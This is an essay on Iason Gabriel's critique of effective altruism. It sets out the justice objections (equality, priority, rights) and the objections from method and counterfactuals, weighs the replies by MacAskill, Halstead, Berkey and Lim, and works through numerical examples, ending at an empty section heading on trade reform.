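# Iason Gabriel's "Effective Altruism and Its Critics" and the justice objections

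## The article and the movement it examines

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), the political philosopher Iason Gabriel sets out and weighs the main objections to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. Gabriel wrote the article at Oxford. It was first released online and then published in volume 34, number 4 of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. He tests the movement against five hypothetical choices facing a donor, then asks whether it can help to change institutions.

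The movement was young at the time. According to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019), seventeen people at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford organisation, settled on the name in December 2011. William MacAskill was one of them. The underlying idea is older and owes much to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve famine. By 2015 two organisations had turned it into practical advice. GiveWell researched charities and published a short list of the best. Giving What We Can, founded by the philosopher Toby Ord, asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* brought the case to a wide public that year. MacAskill calculated that the same money could do about a hundred times more for someone in extreme poverty than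 for a person in a rich country who spent it on themselves.

Gabriel takes this promise seriously. Private giving in the United States exceeded $200 billion a year, more than all the world's development aid, and very little of it reached the poorest people. If effective altruists could persuade donors to give even slightly better, the effect might be very large.

Aid workers and activists also want to help the poorest, yet many resisted effective altruism. Gabriel puts this down partly to rivalry. Effective altruists had told long-established charities to prove their work was effective, and Singer had announced in the *Guardian* that he wanted to shame them into it. But Gabriel thinks the critics had deeper worries too. If effective altruists are wrong about what counts as good, or how to measure it, they may do harm by drawing money away from other important work.

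Gabriel first published such worries in July 2015, when *Boston Review* asked eleven people to respond to an essay by Singer. In *Response to effective altruism*, Gabriel (2015) called for more pluralism about value, and the subtitle in *Boston Review* gave the central complaint: "Focusing on the greatest gain may lead to systematic neglect." A longer draft, "What's Wrong with Effective Altruism?", followed. The philosopher John Danaher summarised it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in January 2016, and thought it so fair-minded that he could not tell whether Gabriel supported the movement. For the journal version, Gabriel renamed several of the objections and chose a milder title. In the last note he thanks MacAskill, Ord and Nick Beckstead, who had all helped to choose the movement's name, for their advice.

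### Thin and thick effective altruism

Gabriel's argument depends on a distinction between two versions of effective altruism. Thin effective altruism is the claim that we should do the most good we can, and that this means using a substantial part of our spare resources to improve the world. It leaves open what the good is, but it includes the methodological claim that careful analysis of evidence can yield sound general advice on how to have an impact.

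Thick effective altruism adds three commitments. The first is welfarism, the view that outcomes are good or bad only because of how well individuals' lives go. The second is consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, which here means the largest sum of welfare. The third is a preference for quantitative scientific evidence. Effective altruists got much of this evidence from randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign an intervention by chance so that researchers can separate its effect from other causes. In the early years they also relied on the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a measure of health loss that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health.

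Gabriel directs his criticism at the thick version of effective altruism. He grants that not everyone in the movement holds all of its beliefs, but says that these beliefs explain many of the movement's judgments and much of what sets it apart. He then raises nine objections, in three groups.

| Group | Objection | The charge against effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Equality | They give a fair spread of benefits no weight of its own |
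| | Priority | They pass over the very poorest, who are the hardest people to help |
| | Rights | They accept grave harm to a few in return for gains to many |
| Method | Observational bias | They favour what RCTs can test over campaigns and national programmes |
| | Quantification bias | They use measures that leave out goods such as autonomy and hope |
| | Instrumental bias | They lean towards experts' solutions and neglect participation and democratic control |
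| Effectiveness | Counterfactuals | They overstate what a small donation adds, since large foundations would probably fill the gap |
| | Public attitudes to poverty | They use a language of charity that hides the political causes of poverty |
| | Cause-neutrality | They switch causes as the evidence changes, while reform of laws and institutions needs people who persist |

Gabriel says the objections are cogent enough to raise the question of whether effective altruism is effective at all. But he argues that effective altruists can meet most of them, though sometimes only by significantly changing how they work, and that "the movement as a whole is worthy of our support". The largest change he proposes is to how effective altruists advise donors. They would let donors choose, within limits, the values they care about, and would then work out the best options for each set of values. An option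 that did well under several sets would be a robust recommendation.

This sets Gabriel apart from the movement's harsher critics. Crary (2021) rejects the programme outright in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*. Jeff McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, complained that his fellow philosophers' attacks on the movement were often contemptuous and weakly argued. Gabriel's article is neither, and the movement's defenders answered it at length.

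### The dispute over the target

Defenders of effective altruism usually answered that Gabriel had described some effective altruists and not effective altruism itself. Singer had made a similar argument in 2015, when he wrote in reply to the *Boston Review* forum that the movement has no party line on whether justice matters in itself. He added that evidence for a better strategy could never refute effective altruism, because effective altruists would then adopt that strategy. The economist Eva Vivalt, in *In defense of effective altruism*, granted that many criticisms of the movement's chosen charities were valid but denied that effective altruism implied those choices. Ben Kuhn, also a sympathetic reader, treated Singer's reply as a rhetorical trick in *The Slippery Utilitarian*.

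The full-length version came out in March 2017 and had six authors, including staff of GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, argue that many of the criticisms fail to separate effective altruism from something narrower. They say Gabriel treats it as roughly utilitarianism (the theory that we should maximise total well-being) applied to global health projects with support from RCTs and DALYs. They define it as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the result. An objection to what some members believe or recommend is therefore not necessarily an objection to effective altruism itself. They also point to organisations that work on animal suffering, career advice and the risk of human extinction. In their view, several objections fail, but others raise issues that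 need much more study. Gabriel commented on their draft.

The figures that MacAskill gives for 2017 partly support Gabriel's thick description of the movement. In a survey of the movement, 52.8 per cent of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12.6 per cent towards some other form of consequentialism, against 9.1 per cent for virtue ethics and deontology (the view that duties limit what we may do for the sake of good results) combined. Respondents were self-selected, so the figures are only suggestive, but Gabriel seems to be right about the majority's moral theory. The evidence on causes is more mixed. Extreme poverty was the most popular priority, at 41 per cent. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, spent 42 per cent of its grants on global health and development and the rest on other causes, including farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and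 risks from AI.

Gabriel mentions the organisations working on animals and on existential risk, and says that he leaves animals aside for lack of space. His choice of a narrow focus is fair for an article about aid. His argument is weaker when he moves from what the thick version implies to what effective altruists would do, since the second claim needs evidence about actual recommendations.

The reply to Gabriel also has a gap. When it appeared on an online forum for effective altruists, a reader noted that it faulted Gabriel for not showing that the movement's recommendations depend on utilitarianism, yet did not show that they are independent of it. Halstead and colleagues answered that defeating an argument for a claim is different from proving the claim false. They are right about the logic, but this leaves open whether the movement's recommendations survive Gabriel's objections, even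 though its definition does.

### Two attempts to say what the movement believes

MacAskill offered his definition two years later to clear up such misunderstandings. It has an intellectual part, which is using evidence and careful reasoning to learn how a fixed amount of money or time can do the most good, tentatively understood in "impartial welfarist terms", and a practical part, which is acting on what is learned. On this account, effective altruism is a project and makes no claim about what anyone ought to do.

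The phrase about the good means that two possible worlds with the same finite set of people are equally good if we can pair each person in one with someone in the other who is exactly as well off. Suppose Ann has a well-being of 10 and Ben has 2. A world in which they swap places is equally good, so it doesn't matter who gets which life, and only well-being counts. But the rule leaves open whether 10 and 2 is better than 5 and 5. A utilitarian prefers the first because its total is 12 rather than 10, while an egalitarian may prefer the second. Both can be effective altruists under this definition, as can someone who thinks benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

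Two of Gabriel's three justice objections do not follow from the definition. On rights, MacAskill and Pummer's *Effective altruism* adds the words "without violating any side-constraints", meaning moral limits on what we may do to people even to bring about a better outcome. Of Gabriel's three thick commitments, the definition drops consequentialism and any special reliance on randomised controlled trials, and keeps welfarism only as a working assumption.

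That remainder matters because MacAskill himself thinks it unlikely that effective altruists would work to correct an injustice if they could do more good by leaving it in place, which is close to what the critics complain about. He also compares writing the definition to engineering, and says he wanted it to match what the movement does and to appeal to people with many different moral views. Because he designed it partly for broad appeal, the definition is poor evidence that the movement's practice is equally broad.

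Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, takes issue with Gabriel's terms. If someone can accept the thin version, reject the thick one and still be an effective altruist, then thick effective altruism is not a version of effective altruism at all. It is effective altruism plus a moral theory that many members happen to hold. Berkey's own list of core commitments has three items:

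- people's needs and morally important interests give us strong reasons to act;
- everyone's interests matter equally, wherever they live;
- we should decide how to help on the basis of the best evidence we can get at reasonable cost.

He then adds a fourth, that well-off people have some obligation to help. He disagrees with MacAskill here for a practical reason. Without this obligation, the definition of effective altruism is too thin to support effective altruists' best-known criticisms, which are of people who give to the local opera house, or who give nothing and buy luxuries. If effective altruists claim only that donors should follow their own considered preferences, they can't object to a donor who really does prefer opera. Adding that people may keep their money but must give effectively if they give doesn't help much, because someone who may spend the money on golf for love of golf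 may presumably also spend it on a favourite charity for love of that charity.

### Guide dogs and trachoma

Chong-Ming Lim's *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity* (2019) turns this difficulty into an objection to the reply by Halstead and colleagues. Lim accepts their account, in which effective altruism is open to different moral views, causes and methods of gathering evidence, and requires only that people be as effective as they can. Lim then asks what this account implies for the movement's standard example of a wasteful donation.

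In that example, which both Singer and MacAskill use, training a guide dog and providing it to one blind person costs about $40,000 to $50,000. For $20 to $100, a donor can prevent someone in a poor country from developing trachoma, an infection that causes blindness. The money for one dog would therefore spare between 400 and 2,500 people the disease. Singer and MacAskill conclude that giving to the guide-dog charity is a poor use of money, and Singer suggests that people who give to it act on feeling or personal attachment.

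Lim replies that the comparison works only if both charities have the same aim. Preventing trachoma reduces the well-being lost to blindness. Providing a guide dog may serve a different aim, a fair and inclusive society in which blindness does not shut people out of public places and ordinary opportunities. A society could do very well by one standard and badly by the other. Fully stated, the criticism is only that trachoma charities are better *at promoting well-being*, and the guide-dog donor can accept this and keep giving as before. Effective altruists could still object if another charity trained equally good dogs in the same country for less money, but that is a much smaller complaint than their original one.

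Lim considers several responses open to effective altruists. They might argue that inclusion is valuable only because it makes lives go better, or that their recommended charities also do more to promote inclusion. Either argument might succeed, but they have to make it, and Lim thinks Singer merely asserts the point when he says that all such charities aim at the well-being of the poor. Or effective altruists might admit that their criticism comes from a thick view and need not be justified to people who reject that view. But then they could give those people no reason to accept it, which is a serious problem for a movement that wants to recruit them. Finally, they might limit their openness, since nobody thinks that a charity for refining people's taste in wine should qualify. But then they must say which moral commitments set the limits.

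Berkey and MacAskill both require that everyone's interests count equally wherever they live, which weakens Lim's case without disposing of it. A donor who cares about inclusion would then have to care about blind people in Malawi as much as those in Manchester, and might well find cheaper ways to help them take part in society than guide dogs at $40,000 each. The donor is therefore open to criticism again, but the famous ratio of 400 to 2,500 does not support it, because that ratio compares a guide dog with cases of disease prevented and does not measure the price of inclusion.

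The size of the ratio should still trouble most guide-dog donors. Most people who value inclusion also value well-being, and a donor who values both must believe that one person's fuller access to society outweighs sparing at least 400 people a disease that can blind them. Some may believe this, perhaps because they think we owe fellow citizens a kind of fair treatment that we do not owe strangers. Effective altruists can tell these donors they are wrong only by defending impartiality as a moral claim, which means giving up neutrality between moral views.

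## Two villages, the ultra-poor and sweatshops: the objections from justice

Lim's guide-dog donor cares about something other than total well-being. The justice objections concern three more such values: equality, priority for the worst off, and rights. For each, Gabriel describes a choice in which thick effective altruists, who consider only total well-being, would reach a conclusion that many people find unjust.

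### Two Villages

Gabriel imagines two villages in different countries that both need help, do not know about each other and never interact. A donor can fund a programme that divides the money equally between them, or one that spends it all in one village and achieves a slightly larger total gain. Gabriel sets the case up this way to remove the practical reasons for worrying about inequality. Effective altruists accept that inequality can breed resentment, let some people dominate others and erode public goods, but none of this can happen between these two villages.

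Suppose both villages start equally badly off. Splitting the money equally gives each village 50 units of welfare, for a total of 100. Concentrating it gives one village 102 and the other 0, for a total of 102, so thick effective altruists concentrate the money. An egalitarian also counts the gap between the villages, which is 0 under the equal split and 102 otherwise. If each unit of gap makes an outcome worse by *k*, concentrating the money is worth 102 − 102*k*, which is less than 100 once *k* is more than 2/102, or about 0.02.

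So a donor who gives equality even a fiftieth of the weight they give welfare should choose the equal split. The case is persuasive largely because the difference in welfare is so small, so we can learn little from it about how much welfare we should give up for equality. If concentrating the money produced 150 units, *k* would have to be more than a third to justify the equal split.

Effective altruists could deny that equality is good in itself. Danaher (2016), in *Justice-Related Objections to Effective Altruism*, points out that philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Michael Huemer do deny it. One familiar reason is that if the gap itself is bad, destroying everything the lucky village gained would make things better in one way, although nobody would benefit. An egalitarian with a *k* of 0.02 would have to accept this, even while thinking that the destruction made things much worse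 overall.

A better reply is that effective altruists can count equality as part of the good, as MacAskill's definition allows, and choose the equal split. Danaher notes that it is then difficult to decide how much weight equality should get. This reply defends effective altruism in general, but it concedes Gabriel's objection to the thick version.

The case is also less useful as a guide to real donations than it looks. If one village were poorer, an equal split would leave the gap as it was, and an egalitarian would send more to the poorer one. Real donors give alongside others, so someone who cares about equality should look at what each village will have after everyone has given. For a small donor, that may well mean giving everything to one village.

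### Ultra-poverty

Here the donor chooses between two programmes for people in extreme poverty. One works with literate men in cities and lifts many of them out of poverty permanently. The other works mainly with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who start out worse off. It has some success but raises total welfare less. Thick effective altruists would fund the programme for the men.

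Gabriel thinks this conflicts with the priority principle, on which a benefit matters more the worse off, in absolute terms, the person who receives it. Unlike equality, priority involves no comparison between people: a widow's claim to help would be just as strong if everyone else were as poor as she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* gives a mathematical version. We take each person's lifetime well-being, convert it with a function that always rises but gets flatter as it rises, and add up the results. The square root is one such function. In this example, the same amount of money could help either a man or a widow:

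| | Well-being before | Well-being after | Gain | Gain in square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literate man | 25 | 36 | 11 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Illiterate widow | 4 | 12.25 | 8.25 | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 |

A donor would help the man if she added up well-being, but the widow if she added up its square roots. Prioritarians can disagree about how much extra weight the worse off should get, so the priority principle alone does not settle the case. If we raise well-being to the power of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the man's gain counts for about 7.0 and the widow's for about 6.1. A prioritarian who used this milder weighting would agree with the thick effective altruist.

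One decision of this kind might not seem very unjust, but Gabriel is more worried about what happens when effective altruists repeat it. Illiteracy, chronic illness, disability and remoteness make people very poor and also expensive to help, so donors who compare cost-effectiveness pass over the ultra-poor every time. After a donor helps one group of literate men, there is usually another group to help. The widows get nothing until the easier cases run out, even though no donor ever decides to abandon them.

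There is now good evidence that donors face this choice. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied 4,749 households eligible for cash transfers from a charity in rural Kenya. Because the timing of the transfers varied at random, they could estimate how much different kinds of household gained from the money and how poor they would have been without it. The poorest half of households consumed 45 per cent less per person than the half that gained most, but the effect of the cash on consumption was 64 per cent larger in the half that gained most. Households headed by young or old people were more likely to be among the poorest, and those headed by middle-aged people among the biggest gainers.

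This supports Gabriel's factual claim that the poorest people are often harder to help, but gives less support to the view that donors should choose them anyway. In the published version, Haushofer and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing households only by how poor they are is unattractive unless one has extremely redistributive preferences. The earlier version adds that this is one programme in one place, and that giving cash to the people who gain most may strengthen the case for directing other programmes at the poorest. With that mix of programmes, the widows would receive at least some help.

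Effective altruists might also reply that priority to the worst-off is a principle for states. One argument for the principle, from John Rawls, is that a state must be able to justify its institutions to the worst-off people it coerces. Private donors do not coerce anyone, so this argument would not apply to them. Danaher thinks this reply would let effective altruists off on a technicality, since some private philanthropists have power comparable to a state's. It seems better to accept the principle and choose how much weight to give the worst-off, which MacAskill's definition also allows.

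Effective altruists can fairly add that most other giving fares worse than theirs under the priority principle. A donor who switches from supporting a local museum to helping poor men in Dhaka is already following the principle much more closely.

### Sweatshop

In the last justice case, dangerous and badly regulated factories have spread quickly through a poor country. They have lifted many people out of poverty, but more workers now die in accidents. A group of NGOs asks the donor to pay for a campaign that would probably persuade the government to pass safety laws, though the laws would also reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel believes most effective altruists would refuse, even if they had nothing else to spend the money on.

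Gabriel bases this prediction on MacAskill's argument in *Doing Good Better* that poor people are better off with sweatshops than without them. But MacAskill was writing about shoppers who boycott sweatshop goods, and his argument does not easily apply to safety laws. A boycott threatens jobs without making any factory safer, while a safety law saves lives. Suppose a law would save 100 lives a year and eliminate 5,000 jobs, and we value a life at 1,000 units and a job at 10. The law then gains 100,000 units and loses 50,000, so even a strict utilitarian would fund the campaign. If it eliminated 15,000 jobs, the utilitarian would refuse. Gabriel gives no figures, so his prediction is little more than a guess.

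His moral objection does not depend on the prediction, because he rejects settling the matter by such a sum. He defines a right as a justified claim to some form of treatment that "resists simple aggregation", meaning the adding up of benefits or harms to different people. On this view, a worker has a right to adequate protection from dangerous conditions, and higher incomes for many others cannot override it. It is unfair for some people to die or suffer serious injuries for the sake of other people's gains.

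MacAskill and Pummer give an example of what unlimited aggregation implies. If curing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units and preventing a death is worth 1,000, then curing 200,001 headaches does more good than saving two lives. Many people reject this, but most accept a more limited kind of aggregation, which implies that it is better to save two million people from losing their legs than to save two from death. The verdict on Sweatshop therefore depends on whether the workers' gains are more like cured headaches or saved legs, and wages that take a family out of extreme poverty are surely more like saved legs.

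A defender of sweatshops might say that the workers chose these jobs. Gabriel replies with a point the philosopher Debra Satz made about child labour, that an unjust set of options does not become just because someone freely picks one of them. This is a good answer to a factory owner who says that the workers agreed to the risk. It is less helpful to a donor, who also has to ask what the workers would do without these jobs, because an unfair offer can still be the best one they have.

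A donor who declines to fund the campaign does not seem to violate anyone's rights. The factory owners put the workers in danger, and the government fails to protect them. The donor has not injured anyone or used anyone as a means to other people's prosperity. If rights are limits on what we may do to people, the donor has respected them. But a donor who invested in the factories or paid lobbyists to defeat the safety laws would be taking part in the harm.

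Gabriel therefore needs a more demanding view of rights to criticise the refusal. In a note, he mentions the economist Amartya Sen's view, which treats respect for rights as a goal, so that violations make an outcome worse and we have reason to prevent them, whoever commits them. A donor with this goal would have a reason to fund the campaign, but would also have to compare the rights at stake on each side, which would probably bring back some form of aggregation.

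People who lose their jobs may have rights at stake too. According to Danaher, Gabriel's earlier draft considered whether a right to subsistence might outweigh the right to reasonable working conditions. Gabriel gave up the idea because sweatshop workers lack security in having what they need, which the philosopher Henry Shue considers part of subsistence. But people who cannot find work at all may have even less security.

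### Gabriel's remedies

Gabriel argues that effective altruists cannot be sure consequentialism is true, and that they will put off potential supporters if they dismiss fairness. He therefore suggests changes they could make without giving up consequentialism or first agreeing on a moral theory.

The smallest change is to use equality and priority as tie-breakers. When estimates of welfare are too uncertain to separate two options, effective altruists would choose the more equal one, or the one that helps worse-off people. In a note, Gabriel concedes that this would not change the verdict in Two Villages or Ultra-poverty, since in both cases we know which option produces more welfare. But tie-breakers would matter more in practice, because nobody who evaluates charities can reliably tell a welfare total of 102 from a total of 100. A real donor in Two Villages would almost always face a tie.

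A version of this idea was already in use. Giving What We Can's *Is Charity About Helping the Poorest?* (2016) drew on a World Health Organization report. In that report, eighteen health economists, ethicists and practitioners proposed sorting health programmes into priority classes by cost-effectiveness and deciding borderline cases by other considerations, including how badly off the recipients were. Giving What We Can told donors they might reasonably treat charities the same way, but it continued to evaluate charities itself by adding up benefits.

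Gabriel also proposes a rights audit, in which effective altruists would check whether the programmes they recommend seriously harm anyone, and look more closely at those that do. This is sensible, but it would not help with Sweatshop, because the audit would cover programmes that the movement supports, and the complaint in Sweatshop is about a campaign that it would not support.

Gabriel's larger proposal is to fit advice to the donor's values. Consequentialists would get the existing recommendations, egalitarians and prioritarians would get estimates that give extra weight to distribution, and donors who care most about rights would get a list of options without objectionable trade-offs. This could change the answer in the two villages, ultra-poor and sweatshop cases, but only for donors who already hold the relevant values. If most donors to the movement were consequentialists, most of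 its money would still not go to the widows. Lim identifies another drawback, which is that the more moral views effective altruists accept in a donor, the fewer donations they can criticise.

Gabriel offers bed nets against malaria as an option that does well under several sets of values, a suggestion he credits to Beckstead, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The nets help some of the poorest people in the world, give a normal lifespan to children who would otherwise have died, and do not infringe anyone's rights.

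### Bed nets and the missing ranking

Bed nets are also central to the movement's reply. Halstead and colleagues say it is reasonable to believe that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes the nets, does very well by egalitarian, prioritarian and sufficientarian standards. Sufficientarians hold that what matters is that everyone has enough.

There is good evidence for this. In 2016 Giving What We Can rated the people helped by its four top charities on their health and social and economic position. It judged those helped by the Against Malaria Foundation to be very badly off in both respects. People who die of malaria lose 65 years of life on average. The disease mostly affects the poorest people in poor countries, who are also the least likely to have bought a net. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives should count a child who dies before five among the worst off.

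So the justice objections give donors little reason to reject the movement's best-known recommendation. Defenders can also fairly complain that Gabriel does not name a real recommendation that resembles Two Villages or Ultra-poverty, but the review by Giving What We Can contains a candidate. Two of the review's four charities treated children for parasitic worms, partly or mainly through schools. Giving What We Can acknowledged that the very worst-off children might not go to school and so miss the treatment, although they could still benefit if it reduced the spread of infection around them. Reaching those children would presumably cost more per child, so donors face the choice in Ultra-poverty on a small scale.

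McMahan's low opinion of the movement's philosophical critics does not answer the justice objections either. *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* is mainly about Amia Srinivasan, John Gray, Nakul Krishna, Lisa Herzog and an older review by Martha Nussbaum, and does not discuss Gabriel. Several of these critics borrow Bernard Williams's argument that utilitarianism cuts people off from their own projects and attachments. McMahan replies that this would prove too much, because if my projects can excuse me from saving a stranger, they should also be able to excuse me from the duty not to kill one. That is a strong answer to Williams's followers, but it does not address whether an illiterate widow should be helped before a literate man. McMahan also says that he found some economists' criticisms quite forceful.

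A reader on the forum where Halstead and colleagues posted their reply raised a stronger objection to the bed-net argument. The reader thought "reasonable to believe" was a weak claim to offer people who care about equality. The reader also said that nobody had made a concerted effort to work out what non-utilitarians value, turn it into measures and evaluate charities by them. Another reader called this demonstrably false and named several academics who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, including Ole Norheim, who led a research project on fair priorities in global health.

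But a theory of fair priorities does not rank charities. The 2016 review came closer to doing so. Its author, James Snowden, who also posted it as *Should charity prioritise the worst off?*, was later one of Halstead's co-authors. The review covered only four charities, all of which Giving What We Can had already chosen on other grounds, so it could not have identified a charity that prioritarians should prefer to all four. Snowden acknowledged that other charities might do better than some of the four on fairness.

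Later work has filled only part of the gap. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, from 2024, lets users divide money between projects according to several moral views, including Kantian and egalitarian ones, and can give weight to justice and equity. But its nineteen projects are hypothetical. A later version used four real programmes and showed that moral weights can change their order. With GiveWell's weights, a charity that treats clubfoot came first and Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families, came third. When extra income counted ten times as much, Heifer came first. Other sets of weights gave more importance to disability, years of life lost or farmed animals, but none gave extra weight to people because they were worse off.

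GiveWell's weights favour poor people in one way. They measure income gains by the value of doubling what a person consumes for a year, and doubling costs less for someone who has less. This reflects the fact that a given sum benefits poorer people more. The priority principle would also give more weight to the same improvement in well-being if the recipient were worse off.

People were still asking for a fuller ranking in 2026. In April, Brobin (2026) wanted to compare charities by several standards, including whether they focused on the worst off, and asked for help in *Has Anyone Compiled The Most Effective Charities According to Different Worldviews?* One person recommended Rethink Priorities' tools, but warned that they would identify types of charity rather than particular charities. Another offered a draft post that covered only global health. In May, Rethink Priorities announced the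 Donor Compass, a short quiz that matches donors' values to funds in different cause areas. The announcement lists moral weights, attitudes to risk and discounting of the future among the questions behind the model, but it does not list priority for the worst off.

The reader's 2017 complaint therefore still seems largely right. Rights would be especially hard to include in a ranking because, as Rethink Priorities admits, people who believe in strict moral duties may care more about which acts are permissible than about how much value they produce. Priority for the worse off should be easier to include. It would require an agreed weighting and an estimate of how badly off each charity's recipients are, and Giving What We Can had begun to collect information for such estimates in 2016.

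## AIDS treatment, village water and trade reform: the objections from method and systemic change

A ranking of charities also depends on what evidence evaluators accept and what they measure. Gabriel argues that effective altruists went wrong on both, and so overlooked some of the best ways to help poor people. Thick effective altruists cannot dismiss this criticism as easily as the objections from justice, because it could be right even if total welfare were all that mattered.

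### What trials can test

To test bed nets with an RCT, researchers might pick 100 villages at random out of 200, hand out nets there and compare child deaths in the two groups. With enough villages, the groups should be similar in everything except the nets, so the nets probably explain any large difference. Researchers cannot test a campaign for a new trade law this way. The law would apply to all 200 villages at once, and no other country is similar enough for comparison. The campaign might also take ten years and depend on an election or a scandal that will never happen again.

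Gabriel worries that effective altruists got used to the kind of proof available for bed nets and pills, and ignored work that can't be tested the same way. By his count, all but one of the top charities of GiveWell and Giving What We Can treated neglected tropical diseases, a field with many trials. He also thinks evaluators could unfairly harm campaigning groups by asking for proof that such groups cannot produce.

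Effective altruists can use other evidence, and Gabriel notes that some had begun to. Open Philanthropy had studied natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control create groups they can compare, and concluded that campaigning for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective. Lechterman (2020) is less hopeful, arguing in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* that a movement that insists on measurement will probably choose superficial policy changes and avoid the deeper institutional changes its critics want.

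### Medicine

In Gabriel's AIDS example, a donor chooses between two national plans against HIV. One spends everything on condoms, and the other spends 90 per cent on condoms and 10 per cent on antiretrovirals, the drugs that treat people who already have the virus. Gabriel stipulates that condoms prevent far more harm for the same money, so he expects effective altruists to choose the all-condoms plan. Yet most governments and affected populations have rejected plans that leave people with HIV untreated.

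Suppose $1,000 spent on condoms averts 20 DALYs and $1,000 spent on drugs averts 2. Spending $10 million on condoms would avert 200,000 DALYs, while spending $9 million on condoms and $1 million on drugs would avert 182,000. But the DALY measures only health, and Gabriel thinks the mixed plan also gives people hope. It may be better to live in a society where you can hope for treatment if you fall ill, even if that society helps fewer people overall. Hope can make people feel better about their lives and keep them from giving up on problems they could solve.

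If ten million people live under the plan, the hope needs to be worth only about 16 hours of healthy life to each of them to make up the missing 18,000 DALYs.

This is a good argument against DALYs, but not against welfarism. If hope makes lives go better, an evaluator who leaves it out has mismeasured welfare, and a welfarist has reason to correct the mistake. Gabriel acknowledges that GiveWell had already distanced itself from the DALY when he wrote. A welfarist could also ask whether a 10 per cent share would treat enough people to justify anyone's hope.

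In a note, Gabriel also argues for the mixed plan from the priority principle, because people who have HIV are worse off than people who might catch it. Better measurement of welfare would not answer this argument.

The contrast between treatment and prevention is also too sharp, because antiretrovirals make people with HIV much less likely to infect others. Evaluators are not now behaving as Gabriel predicted. GiveWell's *How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) lists HIV treatment among the areas where the organization wants to make more grants.

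### Participation

Here a group of villagers need a water and sanitation system to protect them from parasites. The donor can pay national contractors to build it, or fund a project in which the villagers help design and build it. Both approaches have worked before, but the villagers lack expertise, and the systems they help build tend to work less well.

An evaluator who compares the two systems on the day they open will choose the contractors. Gabriel thinks this comparison leaves out three advantages of the villagers' project. People gain autonomy and self-esteem when they decide what happens to their community and bring it about. They may take better care of a system they built, so it may last longer. They also learn skills they can use on the next project.

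Most of this is again a matter of counting the benefits properly. If the contractors' system prevents 100 infections a year for five years and the villagers' system prevents 80 a year for ten, the contractors' system prevents 500 infections in total and the villagers' system prevents 800. A welfarist should choose the villagers' system, and should also count the villagers' skills as a benefit. Only a donor who values autonomy for its own sake, and not for its effect on people's lives, has a further reason to choose it that a welfarist must ignore.

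Gabriel says only that villagers' systems may last longer, and whether they do is an empirical question. Recent experience supports his general warning about technical solutions. In outside surveys of water chlorination programmes in Uganda and Malawi, chlorine use was significantly lower than GiveWell had expected. The surveys show that a cheap, proven technology can fall short because of what people do with it, though not that villagers' participation would have helped. GiveWell is also running four pilots in Nigeria to check its desk research against local knowledge, which lets local people correct the donors' facts but doesn't give them a share in the donors' decisions.

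### Private aid and public control

Gabriel has a related worry that foundations, unlike politicians, don't have to justify their decisions to voters who can remove them, even when the foundations pay for another country's clinics. He cites evidence that services run by outsiders can sometimes weaken a state, which harms the worst-off people most.

Lechterman explains that free health services from abroad might relieve a government of pressure to provide its own, draw skilled staff away from public agencies and give citizens less reason to hold officials to account. Malaria and parasitic worms persist partly because public institutions fail. Japan's Yamanashi Prefecture had suffered from schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, for four hundred years. It declared the disease eradicated in 1996, after a campaign by local governments. GiveWell admitted in 2016 that it had little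 idea whether donations for bed nets displaced government spending.

These harms are serious if they occur, but a donor has to compare them with the deaths that the nets prevent. A better health ministry would come too late for children at risk of malaria this year.

The democratic worry also applies to political advocacy, the alternative that many critics prefer. Lechterman points out that when rich people put more money into political campaigns, they can drown out poorer people. Unlike a foreign donor who hands out bed nets, one who pays for a lobbying campaign may help to change a country's laws. Gabriel asks effective altruists to support more advocacy and to worry more about accountability, but it isn't obvious that they can easily do both.

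### Who would have paid anyway?

Effective altruists often ask what would have happened otherwise. They use this test to argue for neglected causes, and to argue that someone might do more good by earning a high salary and donating it than by taking a charity job that another applicant would do equally well. Gabriel applies the same test to effective altruists' own donations.

In December 2014 GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, could use another $25 million to $30 million in the coming year. Three months later the foundation Good Ventures gave it $25 million. If Good Ventures and similar foundations will fill any remaining funding gap, a small donor who gives $1,000 to a recommended charity mainly saves a foundation $1,000.

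Gabriel considers why large funders had not already filled all the funding gaps. They may have other good uses for the money, may not want a charity to depend on one donor, or may fear that small donors would lose interest in the movement if nothing cheap and effective were left to fund. He thinks at least one of them would still step in if small donations fell.

He may be right, but a foundation can still do good with the money it saves. Suppose a dollar does 10 units of good at a top charity, there is an 80 per cent chance that a foundation would have filled the gap, and the foundation's next-best grant does 6 units per dollar. The small donor's dollar then does 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 units of good. If the foundation would leave the saved money in the bank, the figure falls to 2. So the objection is strong only if large funders have nothing nearly as good to spend their money on. Gabriel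 suggests that some foundations struggled to spend what they had.

Whether others would fund the work without a small donor's gift now varies by programme. GiveWell says that it or other donors already fund vitamin A supplements in most countries where they are cost-effective, so a small donor there may well be replaceable. It had thought malaria treatment was similarly funded until governments cut aid in 2025, when it found gaps and began to fill them. GiveWell also appeals for gifts to a fund that it can spend on any programme, and says there that it expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026. A donor to that fund pays for whatever GiveWell would otherwise have left out, which is probably a little worse than its best grants.

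### Trade reform and constancy

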